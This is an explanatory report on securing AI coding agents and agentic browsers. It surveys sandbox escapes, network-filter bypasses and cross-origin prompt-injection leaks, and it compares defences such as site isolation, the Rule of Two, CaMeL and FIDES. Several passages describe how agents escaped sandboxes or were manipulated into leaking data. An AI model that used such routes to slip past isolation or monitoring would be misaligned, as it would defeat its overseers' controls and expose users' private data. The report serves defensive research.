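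*DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that Cato AI Labs reported in the code that set Cursor's sandbox boundary. In one, Cursor took part of the sandbox's policy from a value that the model supplied, so a manipulated model could widen its own limits. In the other, a check on file paths gave the wrong answer when it could not determine where a link led. Cursor first rejected the reports because its threat model did not cover misuse of connected tools, but it reopened them three days later and fixed both flaws in version 3.0.

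In October 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter. An agent could get an approved server to pass data to an unapproved one while checking a digital certificate. Vercel told the researchers it needed time to develop a fix.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command from them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading and running such settings until the user agrees.

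Claude Code's network filter also failed at least once. According to VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*, the filter and the operating system could interpret the same address differently, so the filter could approve one destination while the computer connected to another.

### Did the mature layers hold?

In May 2026, Anthropic drew a general lesson from its own products: "the standard primitives held while our own work around them exposed flaws". By standard primitives it means hypervisors, system-call filters and container software that attackers have been testing for years. This lesson can be checked against findings from other companies' products and a later finding from Anthropic's.

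| Finding | What failed | Did the vendor build it for the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity's forbidden list | The policy for Seatbelt | Yes |
| Codex's "safe" command | The rule for skipping approval | Yes |
| Cato's two Cursor flaws | The code that set and checked the boundary | Yes |
| Vercel Sandbox leak | The network filter | Yes |
| Claude Code's flaws | Start-up code and network filter | Yes |
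| Project settings and the Docker service | The link between the agent and older tools | The tools no, the link yes |
| Cowork escape of July 2026 | The Linux kernel and the way Cowork shared files | The kernel no, the sharing yes |

The first five rows fit well. Seatbelt, for example, enforced the policy that Google gave it, and the policy was wrong. Vercel also reports a test whose result is consistent with this. Kimi K3, an openly available model, tried to break out of Vercel's sandbox at the company's direction and explored the virtual machine's kernel, but did not escape. That was one test by the company that sells the sandbox. When Vercel announced a $1 million challenge for hackers, it wrote that isolation holds only if the virtual machine and the network controls around it both hold.

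The Cowork escape is the best counterexample. The Hacker News' *Sandbox Escape* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI connected one folder to a new Cowork session, and that the agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac. The agent used a flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel to gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine. Techzine explains that the virtual machine also had a writable connection to the Mac's file system. So a mature component failed, but the failure reached the Mac only because of how Anthropic had connected the virtual machine to it. In May, Anthropic had written that code inside the virtual machine could access only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder on the Mac. Apparently only the virtual machine's Linux kernel enforced this limit.

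Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls this a partial mitigation, while The Hacker News describes the flaw as patched.

Git and Docker are older and more widely used than any coding agent, and they worked as their designers intended. Attackers could use them because somebody had run an agent where it could change the tools' settings or send them requests.

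Browser escapes also tend to go through surrounding components, as Charrier and colleagues found for 2025, and these components are often old. The Hacker News describes an exploited Chrome flaw from July 2025 in which the layer that passes drawing requests from web pages to the graphics driver did not check its input properly. Graphics drivers had existed for decades, but for most of that time their input came from programs the user had chosen to install.

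A component's age therefore seems to matter less than whether its designers expected hostile input from its current sources. Designers of new components often fail to anticipate such input because nobody has attacked the components yet, and an old component can start receiving input its designers never expected when a new product connects it to an agent. Anthropic's version of the lesson is still useful for deciding where to look first, but a company that followed it too literally might review its own filter and overlook the Git helper that every developer has used for years.

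An editor that runs a project's settings is working normally, so an attacker needs to know only that it runs them, and the editor's documentation probably explains how. This is a large difference from browsers, where escaping through a graphics driver generally requires finding a flaw that makes the driver misbehave and then building a reliable exploit for it.

As with browsers and containers, published findings like these give no failure rate. Accomplish AI estimates that the Cowork flaw exposed about 500,000 users, but this is not a count of victims. The researchers who found the Vercel flaw saw no sign that attackers had used it but could not rule it out. Attackers do target coding agents, as the Cline case showed, but nobody has published a count of attacks that used a sandbox escape.

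The findings also don't show which products are more secure. Cursor appears most often in Pillar's list and is the only product in Cato's, but that could just as easily be because it is popular as because it is less secure. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities is no better guide, because it had an entry for only one of Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's 13 sandbox escapes. They say that a product with few entries probably still has more than a few flaws.

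### Deny by default

Cohen and colleagues recommend that every sandbox deny everything by default. Lisichkin admits that this is "a pain" and that a developer may spend a week chasing unexplained hangs. But operations nobody thought of stay blocked, so an oversight is more likely to lead to a bug report than an escape.

Codex and Cursor already do this for network access and for writing outside the project. It is much harder inside the project folder, where the agent has to be able to change almost anything, so vendors list exceptions. Cursor always protects certain editor, Git and AI agent settings. Codex makes its own settings and Git's data read-only. Anthropic's list for Claude Code also covers some settings in the folders above the project, and users can't exempt an item without turning off file isolation completely. Zed, another code editor, lets an agent ask for extra access but never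 for permission to write to Git's folder, because Git can run commands from there outside the sandbox.

These lists would block several of Pillar's routes, but they are again lists of forbidden things, so when a developer installs a new tool that runs commands from its own settings file, somebody has to add that file. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman also found checks that missed a protected file because the computer accepts more than one name for it. The lists can also block legitimate work. Anthropic warns that some ordinary Git operations fail when they need to replace a protected file.

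### Run helpers under the same policy

A second fix is to run the programs that act on the agent's files inside the same boundary as the agent. Claude Code's sandbox does not do this on its own, because automatic commands and local tool servers run outside it with the user's full access. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container or a virtual machine.

Running every command inside the sandbox also makes it less important to judge commands by name, because the operating system's limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic puts it. Exceptions can remove this protection. If a command fails in the sandbox and the user has already approved that type of command, Claude Code can run it again outside without asking, unless the user has turned such retries off. An approval given for convenience then also serves as permission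 to leave the sandbox. OpenAI has instead made its judgement of commands more precise. In one of Codex's stricter modes, Git options that change a command's output or configuration now need approval.

Lisichkin argues that any sandbox that shares the host's kernel is "the wrong shape for this problem". A virtual machine would probably have stopped the first Antigravity escape, but it would not have stopped most of the others if the user's own editor still opened the same folder. Docker's *Default security posture* explains that its agent sandboxes share the project folder directly, so the agent's changes appear on the host immediately. Anthropic likewise warns that an agent can still modify the project's code under any approach that lets it write to the project folder.

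The agent could work on a copy, and the user could review the changes before bringing them back. This would stop the editor from running a changed setting seconds after the agent wrote it. But it brings back the inconvenience that led OpenAI to reject Windows Sandbox, and the user would have to notice one harmful setting among possibly hundreds of changed lines.

### Record which files the agent wrote

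Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording whether the user, the downloaded project or the agent created each file. An editor could then ask the user before running a setting the agent wrote, without needing a complete list of dangerous files. The largest class of findings arose because the user's tools treat the agent's files like the user's own. The advice addresses that cause, although it also suits Pillar's business.

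macOS already does something similar. It marks files that a sandboxed program creates and refuses to launch a marked file as an application. Lisichkin's escape from Antigravity worked partly because some kinds of file can't carry the mark. A record of the agent's files would have the same weakness wherever the mark could be lost, for instance when somebody copies the project to another computer.

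Logs are easier to add. OpenAI keeps detailed records of what Codex does inside the company for staff to audit, but Codex exports such records for customers only if they turn the feature on. With a log, an investigator can find out afterwards that the agent wrote the setting, but to stop the command from running, the editor has to check who wrote the setting before the command starts.

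## Can the browser's separation of websites be extended to agents?

The browser's separation of websites can be extended to agents only in part. Cohen and colleagues want developers' tools to record where each file came from. Browsers already keep such a record for web pages and use it to keep websites apart. Researchers and Google have designed ways to apply the same separation to agents, and these can keep a manipulated agent away from websites unrelated to its task. They work less well when the task requires moving data between websites, because a theft can then look like the work the user asked for.

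### A bank page and a hostile page

Suppose a user has a bank's website open in one tab and an attacker's website in another. The attacker's page can run scripts, and the user is still logged in to the bank. The same-origin policy prevents those scripts from reading or changing the bank's page. A page's origin has three parts:

$$o = (\text{scheme},\ \text{host name},\ \text{port})$$

The scheme is usually http or https, the host name is something like www.example.com, and the port is a number that identifies a service on that host. When a script tries to read another page's data, the browser compares the two origins and blocks access unless all three parts match. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even a page at example.com can't read one at www.example.com. The policy also separates a page from any frame embedded in it,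 such as an advertisement, if the two have different origins.

The policy restricts only automatic transfers. Users can still copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into the attacker's, because that is their own decision.

### Site Isolation

Until 2018, Chrome often ran pages from different websites in the same renderer and relied on that renderer to enforce the same-origin policy. An attacker who took over the renderer could bypass the policy and read data from every site inside it.

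Site Isolation moves much of this enforcement out of the renderer. Chrome's broker assigns each renderer to one site and gives it only that site's cookies, stored data and saved passwords. An embedded frame from another site runs in a separate renderer, and the broker passes the few permitted messages between them. Chrome also blocks most documents and data files from other sites before they reach the renderer. It has to let images and scripts through because many pages load them from other sites.

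The boundary is slightly looser than the same-origin policy. Chrome separates sites, which it defines by scheme and registered domain, so www.example.com and mail.example.com may share a renderer. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains that up to 13.4% of page loads change their origin while running, and that a stricter boundary could have broken them.

Google started Site Isolation to contain compromised renderers, but the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws made it urgent. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. Wrong guesses are discarded but leave traces, which a script can use to infer what is in its process's memory. The attack doesn't depend on a browser bug that Google could patch. Keeping other sites' data out of the process helps against both kinds of attack. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*,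 Chrome 67 turned the feature on for all sites on desktop computers, despite the extra memory it needs. Mozilla began similar work on Firefox in April 2018. The Hacker News (2021) quotes a Mozilla engineer who considered process separation the only way to provide the necessary memory protection.

### How an agent connects separate sites

An agent may read the bank's page for one task and the attacker's page for the next, and text from both can end up in the text from which the model generates its next action. If text on the attacker's page persuades the agent to type the bank details into a form, no script has read another origin's data and no renderer has broken out of its process. The browser receives much the same input as when a user copies and pastes.

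The agent can also act on the bank's site with the user's login. An older version of this problem is cross-site request forgery, in which one site makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in. Site Isolation did not prevent that attack either.

Wang and colleagues measured how often agents leak data between origins. An agent first handled private data on one artificial page, such as an airline account, and then did a harmless task on a second page. The second page contained an injected instruction. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the private data into the second page in 99 of 150 runs. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because the researchers knew the agent's task and put the instruction where the agent had to work.

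Data can also leak without an attacker. The researchers asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page and write the summary into a box on that page. The page contained a frame from another origin, and BrowserOS copied the frame's private data into the box every time. They saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two pages separately and neither contained an injection.

### Seven agentic browsers

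In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, published in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products, one of them in two modes. They built harmless pages on two domains. A main page said Alice liked cats, and a frame from the other domain said she liked horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If it mentioned horses, it had read the frame. They repeated failed requests at least three times in new chats and counted a single success as a yes.

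| Product | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Types into pages when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | After permission to switch modes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
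| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

The designs differ widely. Copilot could not see frames within a page, even those from the page's own origin, but it could freely read other tabs. Firefox gave the model only the main page's text, in a prompt visible to the user. At the other extreme, Claude for Chrome could run its own scripts in any page or frame because it is a browser extension with access to every site. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords displayed as dots.

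Roesner and Kohlbrenner got Atlas in Agent Mode to take content from one origin and hand it to another, whether the hostile content was in the outer page or the embedded frame. A hostile frame is the more realistic threat, because an advertisement could steal from the page around it, while sites with private data often block other sites from embedding them. Gemini, Claude and Comet had the access such an attack needs but refused to follow the planted instructions. Those instructions were deliberately simple, so the refusals are weak evidence of how the agents would handle a more skilful attack.

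OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Without one, it is harder to judge how easy the attack would be in practice, but the researchers' main objection still applies, which is that the same-origin policy in these browsers protects users only as well as the model resists manipulation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that users avoid agentic browsers for now.

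### Four trust zones

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from January 2026, divides an agentic browser into four zones: the agent's chat, the outside servers that run the model, the websites that hold the user's data, and the rest of the internet. The company then names four kinds of unsafe transfer:

| Transfer | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | The internet | The chat |
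| Context in | The user's websites | The chat, and often the model's servers |
| Reverse context in | The chat | The user's websites |
| Context out | The chat | The internet |

To steal data from a website, an attacker needs injection, context in, and context out, which correspond to Willison's three capabilities. Reverse context in causes a different kind of harm. In one test, the agent silently logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information.

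As a short-term measure, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. This prevents most of the harm, but the agent can't work in the user's accounts unless the user logs in again. The company also suggests tools limited to a single service and previews of the exact text the model will receive, though it doubts that people would read long previews.

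Its long-term proposal applies the same-origin policy to the chat. The browser would list every origin whose content has entered the conversation. If the list were empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. If it contained one origin, the agent could contact only that origin. If it contained several, the agent could not contact any origin, because nobody could tell which of them had influenced the model.

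This rule needs no judgement from a model, but it would stop much ordinary work. An agent that had read a recipe could not open a supermarket's website to buy the ingredients. The rule also gives little protection within a site. Trail of Bits stole data from an Instagram account by sending its owner a message, which had the same origin as the owner's private messages.

The company also found that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could manipulate the agent into visiting a page that exploits a flaw Google has already repaired.

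### Chrome's origin limits and action checker

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a less restrictive design, which Google announced in December 2025. For each task, Chrome keeps two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from the first set, and both read and act on pages from the second. A "gating function" that never sees web content decides which origins are relevant, and the main model can't add an origin without the function's approval. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from unrelated origins, so text in those frames can't manipulate it.

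The split between reading and acting suits the recipe task. The recipe site can be read-only while the supermarket's site allows clicks and typing. A hostile comment under the recipe might still get the wrong items into the basket, but the agent could not post the user's home address to the recipe site.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the main model proposes. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't directly insert instructions into its input. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic rejects it and the main model has to plan again. But the critic also has less context. It can easily reject sending an email when the task is to buy a T-shirt, but it may have more trouble judging an email that the user did ask for.

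Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens certain banking and medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to ask before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message. The agent has no direct access to saved passwords. When the model writes a web address itself, another check allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private data.

The first version tracked only the origins on which the agent could both read and act. That may be why Gemini could still read frames from other origins when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it a few weeks later. They also asked how Chrome decides what is relevant and whether hostile input could affect that decision.

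Hiding frames does not block hostile text that third-party scripts write directly into the main page. Many sites load such scripts, and the browser treats the text they add as the site's own. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) examined 1,270 real pages and found that browsers attribute 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created each element and shows the model one element at a time, so the text of a nearby advertisement can't affect the model's decision about a button. On 1,091 pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. Those that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks, and it doesn't protect against attacks that span several pages.

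### What does a click mean?

Restricting an agent to certain origins can't separate harmless from harmful actions on the same website. An agent allowed to use a mail site can both open and delete messages by clicking. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. A rule that allows clicks at one position on the screen is useless, because what is there depends on the page and the window size. System calls are easier to filter, since a call to open a file has much the same meaning whichever program makes it.

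Banning particular browser commands doesn't solve the problem either. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from going directly to a website, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

A system called CeLLMate checks the requests that the browser sends to a website's server. Placing an order on Amazon eventually sends a particular kind of request, whichever button the agent clicks. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists these requests and what each one does. Rules allow an action, forbid it, or allow it under a condition, such as a total of no more than $50. CeLLMate can also count orders, so that an agent can't get around that limit by placing two orders of $49. A model picks the rules that fit the user's task, and the user confirms them before the agent starts.

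Meng and colleagues tested the enforcement with 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, taken from a benchmark called WASP. They ran each attack as a script, assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent completely. The rules allowed only reading and writing GitLab issues, and CeLLMate blocked all 12 attacks, including attempts to delete projects and steal access keys.

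All of these attacks needed an action that the rules prohibited. CeLLMate doesn't track where data comes from, so an agent with permission to comment on an issue could put a secret in the comment. The test is good evidence that CeLLMate enforces its rules, but it doesn't show how much harm an agent could still do without breaking them.

The delay grows with the size of the sitemap. Eleven page visits took 13.93 seconds without CeLLMate, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with 100 sitemap entries and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300. This test involved no model. If loading pages took a fifth of an agent's time (an invented share), a 15% increase in loading time would make the whole task only 3% longer.

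Getting websites to take part may be harder. Meng and colleagues wrote 51 entries for GitLab by hand and compare the work to documenting a programming interface. They argue that developers have good reason to protect their users. But Iqbal points out that websites have been slow to adopt even established security mechanisms, and many have done so incompletely. If a sitemap leaves out a dangerous request, the user may be no safer than before.

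### Tasks that need two sites

Some useful tasks move private data to a place where other people can read it. A user might ask an agent to copy order details from a shop and send them to a friend on Discord, a messaging service. The agent needs to read one site and write to the other, so a rule against doing both would block the task.

SOPGuard, a system built by Wang and colleagues, labels everything the agent reads with its origin. Any summary the agent writes gets the labels of all the data that went into it. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin and asks the user for approval if any of them differ. This reduced unauthorised transfers in their benchmark to zero and made tasks 2.07 to 5.79% slower.

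The figure of zero depends on the user's attention, because a transfer counts as authorised once the user approves it. SOPGuard's warning names the two origins, so if an attacker got the agent to send a card number instead of the order details, the warning about data going from the shop to Discord would look just like the one the user expected. Showing the user the exact text would help, at least when it is short.

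SOPGuard also relies on a model to work out which data went into a new piece of text. Labelling the text with every site the agent had visited would remove the need for a model for this, but cause many false alarms. The two stronger models tested scored at least 0.955 out of 1 for agreement with the correct labels. Attacks designed to confuse the labelling raised the leak rate only slightly, though the researchers accept that better attacks may exist.

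| Design | What happens when a task needs two sites | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' origin list | The agent can't open the second site | Misuse within one site |
| Chrome's two sets | Chrome allows it if both sites seem relevant | Leaks to a site where the agent may type |
| CeLLMate | The agent may take permitted actions on each site | Private data in a permitted message |
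| SOPGuard | The user approves each transfer | Approval of the wrong data |

These designs would probably work better together. Chrome's sets could exclude most websites without asking the user, and labels could then limit questions to the few transfers that still cross between sites. The user would see fewer questions and might read them more carefully.

### Changes by late 2026

Google has kept expanding the feature. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that by October 2026, subscribers in India could have Gemini operate websites in Chrome on desktop and Android, though it needed their approval for sensitive actions. Iqbal wrote that month that Chrome's agent hides frames from unrelated origins, which would fill a gap in the first version. But Iqbal's experiments compared INTACT with a conventional planner and did not test Chrome. Roesner and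 Kohlbrenner ran their tests in January and February, so some entries in their comparison may be out of date.

Chrome is also working on WebMCP, a way for websites to offer agents named tools. A tool called "place order" has a clearer meaning than a click, so it could narrow the semantic gap. But the website supplies the tool, and Chrome warns that attackers can manipulate agents through tools the agents trust (Montti, 2026, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*).

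Consent screens on websites have a related weakness, because their designers assumed that a person would click the button. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) found that text planted in a page can make browser agents authorise access that wasn't mentioned in the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest reserving certain sensitive actions for real users by using controls that the agent can't operate.

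## Can an agent's authority be limited to its task?

Developers can limit an agent's authority to its task if somebody can say beforehand which actions and data the task needs. This is realistic for "send today's schedule to my boss" but much less realistic for "deal with my email". Least privilege is the obvious protection for a confused deputy, because nobody can trick a program into using a permission it doesn't have. But Hardy's compiler did the same job every day, while an agent gets a new job with each request, so its permissions have to change each time too.

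### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) borrows from Chrome's Rule of 2 and from Willison's three capabilities. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

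If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. The last property includes changing things, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. Meta gives an example of restricting each property:

| What the developers restrict | Example | How they do it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | A coding agent on a company's internal systems | Filter everything it reads by author |
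| Private data | A web research assistant | Run its browser without the user's logins |
| Changes and communication | A travel assistant | Ask the user to confirm bookings, and open only web addresses that come from trusted sources |

An agent can also switch between these set-ups. It might browse the web first and get access to internal systems only after its outside communication is permanently off.

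Chrome's developers can often satisfy their rule by rewriting a component in a safer language, which takes nothing away from users. Meta's rule has no equivalent fix, because users may want an agent with all three properties. The security company Evoke Security (2025) objects that asking people to confirm actions "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta concedes that users may confirm blindly and that some popular uses, such as agents working in the background, will be hard to fit into the rule.

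The rule is also coarse. An assistant limited to mail from close friends will still read a stranger's text if a friend forwards it. An agent with two of the properties may also have far more of each than its task requires, which is why Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

### Credentials and network rules

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised. Operators can narrow what a credential or a connection is good for without having to interpret the text the agent reads:

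| Limit | What it prevents | What a manipulated agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy outside the sandbox adds the key to approved requests | Theft of the key | Misuse the key through the proxy |
| The token expires after a few minutes | Later use of a stolen token | Misuse it before then |
| The token is read-only | Changes and deletions | Read everything it covers and send it out by another route |
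| The token covers one project | Access to other projects | Do damage inside that project |
| The network rule lists destinations | Contact with other servers | Use any function of a listed server |
| The network rule also specifies the purpose | Other uses of a listed server | Abuse the permitted purpose |

A rule about purpose might let an agent read one project's issues and post comments, but not create access keys on the same website. Anthropic fixed the Cowork leak with a rule of this kind, which limited whose account a request could use. A proxy that enforces such rules usually has to read the contents of encrypted requests, so it handles a lot of private data and becomes part of the trusted computing base.

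The operator also has to consider what a permitted server will do on the agent's behalf. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had restricted its agents' direct connections. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the agents could still reach the internet through the package service, which was meant for downloading packages but could make outside requests for them.

These checks should run somewhere the agent can't alter. Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source personal agents, including the popular OpenClaw, and found that all four enforced file permissions at the same privilege level they used to process input. OpenSSH's developers had separated those two jobs more than 20 years earlier.

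None of these limits helps much when the permitted purpose is sending email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that sensitive data can go out in a plausible message. To stop that, a system has to track where the message's contents and the recipient's address came from.

### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps track of this. It builds on an idea of Willison's from 2023, the "dual LLM" pattern, in which one language model plans and uses tools while another reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request roughly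 like this:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes. The planning model never sees them.
3. The reading model extracts the name and the address from the notes. It can't call tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't start a new action.
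4. The interpreter stores both values and records that they came from the notes. It also keeps a record of who may read each piece of data.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. If the address is not one the user trusts, it can block the message or ask the user.

The final check fixes a weakness in the dual LLM pattern. Text planted in the notes could make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan would stay as the user intended, but the document would go to the attacker. CaMeL's records work somewhat like Hardy's capabilities, except that they are attached to pieces of data and not only to the program that uses them.

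CaMeL normally checks each tool call just before it runs, so a plan can fail after most of the work is done. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. The plan is a program, which is translated into a diagram of its possible steps. A standard verification tool then searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a company computer without approval. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of the path and tries again. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check can reject some safe plans.

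### How many tasks still work?

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. They added that prompt injection was not fully solved, partly because users have to specify and maintain the policies. The protection also stops some legitimate work. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that designs of this kind complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks.

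Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a detailed breakdown for FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. FIDES labels data much as SOPGuard does, but its labels record whether the data is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from two sources gets the stricter combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one file, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, the readers of a summary of both are

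$$\{A, B, C\} \cap \{B, C, D\} = \{B, C\}$$

If any source of a summary is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too. One of FIDES's rules blocks a consequential action if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Another lets the agent send data only to people permitted to read it.

Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can read untrusted data, but doing so restricts what it may do afterwards. It can often avoid reading the data by having a separate model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email proposes a meeting, with only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the details, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them.

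Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got these completion rates when there were no attacks:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Weighted by the number of tasks, this is about 82% for the unrestricted agent and 52% for FIDES. But the researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the unrestricted agent and none against either agent with the rules. This zero is more reliable than the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned, because rewording an attack doesn't change the label on the text, but it still depends on correct labels and suitable rules.

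Some tasks were lost because the model was weak. GPT-4o often confused the names of hidden values, and with o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES rose from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks. Better models won't recover all the losses, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the rules are meant to prevent.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, argue that the usual comparison is unfair because many real agents ask for approval before every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, such an agent completed 24% of tasks without approval, while FIDES completed 50%. A new version, Prudentia, gives the planner the rules so that it can take them into account, and completed 59%. The argument is good for companies that would otherwise require approvals, but weaker for users of tools like Claude Code's auto mode,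 who have already accepted a defence without guarantees in exchange for fewer approval requests.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to declare a document trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but one mistaken approval lets an attacker's email direct everything the agent does afterward.

Results from late 2026 show a similar tradeoff. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that tracks where data comes from. When users granted the shell's approval requests, agents completed 88% of office-type tasks and 68% of tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. When users denied them, the rates fell to 59% and 62%.

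### When to take a tool away

A simpler option is to take away an agent's dangerous tools when it reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to work out when this prevents leaks. The proofs compare the agent with a hypothetical version that has the same plan and limits but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if any information an attacker can get from it could also be obtained from the hypothetical version with some input.

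Suppose a calendar assistant sends the user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send it gains the attacker nothing, because an ordinary meeting request would have worked. If the injection makes the assistant also send a password reset code, the assistant fails the test, because the twin would never send one.

If the agent loses its messaging tool only after reading a hostile email and then a secret, it can send the secret before the tool is removed. Removing the tool before the agent reads the secret may also be too late, because the agent may already have other private data in memory. Dongol proves that permanently removing every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, prevents such leaks. The proof assumes that the agent's plan is fixed in advance, that each injection triggers a single tool call, and that the attacker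 sees the messages but not their timing.

Dongol also examines approvals. If a system treats a user's approval of a reply as permission to send one message with any content, a manipulated agent can send private data instead. Limiting the permission to the exact text approved prevents this, apart from a tiny leak to an attacker who can time the messages. An agent that refuses every action would also pass Dongol's test, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

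### Permissions for one comment

All these systems need rules that suit the task. Christodorescu and colleagues use a small example to show why such rules are hard to write. A user asks a browser agent to comment "we're done" on GitLab issue 745. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no access to anything else in GitLab or the user's browser session. An Android developer can choose permissions in advance because an app does a fixed set of things, but nobody knows the browser agent's task until the user types it.

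Now suppose the user asks the agent to summarise issue 745. The agent no longer needs the comment box. The system could erase the agent's context and work out new permissions from the new request. This is safe, but the agent forgets what it has learned. If the system keeps the context, the new permissions may depend on the text of the issue, which a stranger may have written. The agent may also need permission to read any issue that this one depends on.

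Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages precise enough for software to calculate how each new rule changes the agent's total privileges. That would help an operator notice when a series of reasonable additions has given the agent too much access, but not work out which additions the user wanted.

### Letting a model write the rules

Because the request is in ordinary language, many researchers have a language model translate it into rules. Surapani and colleagues warn that this is circular if the model writes the policy that governs it, because a manipulated prompt could give the agent more authority.

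One way to keep attackers from influencing the rules is to write them before the model sees any outside text. *ClawGuard* (2026) does this by prompting the model with only the system's instructions and the user's task. The model lists the websites, files and commands the task needs, and leaves doubtful commands for the user to approve. But a request like "fix whatever is wrong in issue 745" doesn't contain enough information to write narrow rules. Progent, another system, can adapt to such tasks because it updates its rules as tool results arrive, but those results may include an attacker's text.

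Other researchers check the rules after a model has drafted them. *ActGov* (2026) uses a solver, a program that searches for a case in which the draft would violate a fixed security requirement, such as never letting untrusted text cause an outgoing connection. The system deploys the rules only if the solver proves that no such case exists. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses one model to draft rules in a formal language called Cedar and another to criticise the drafts. On a medical benchmark, the resulting rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones.

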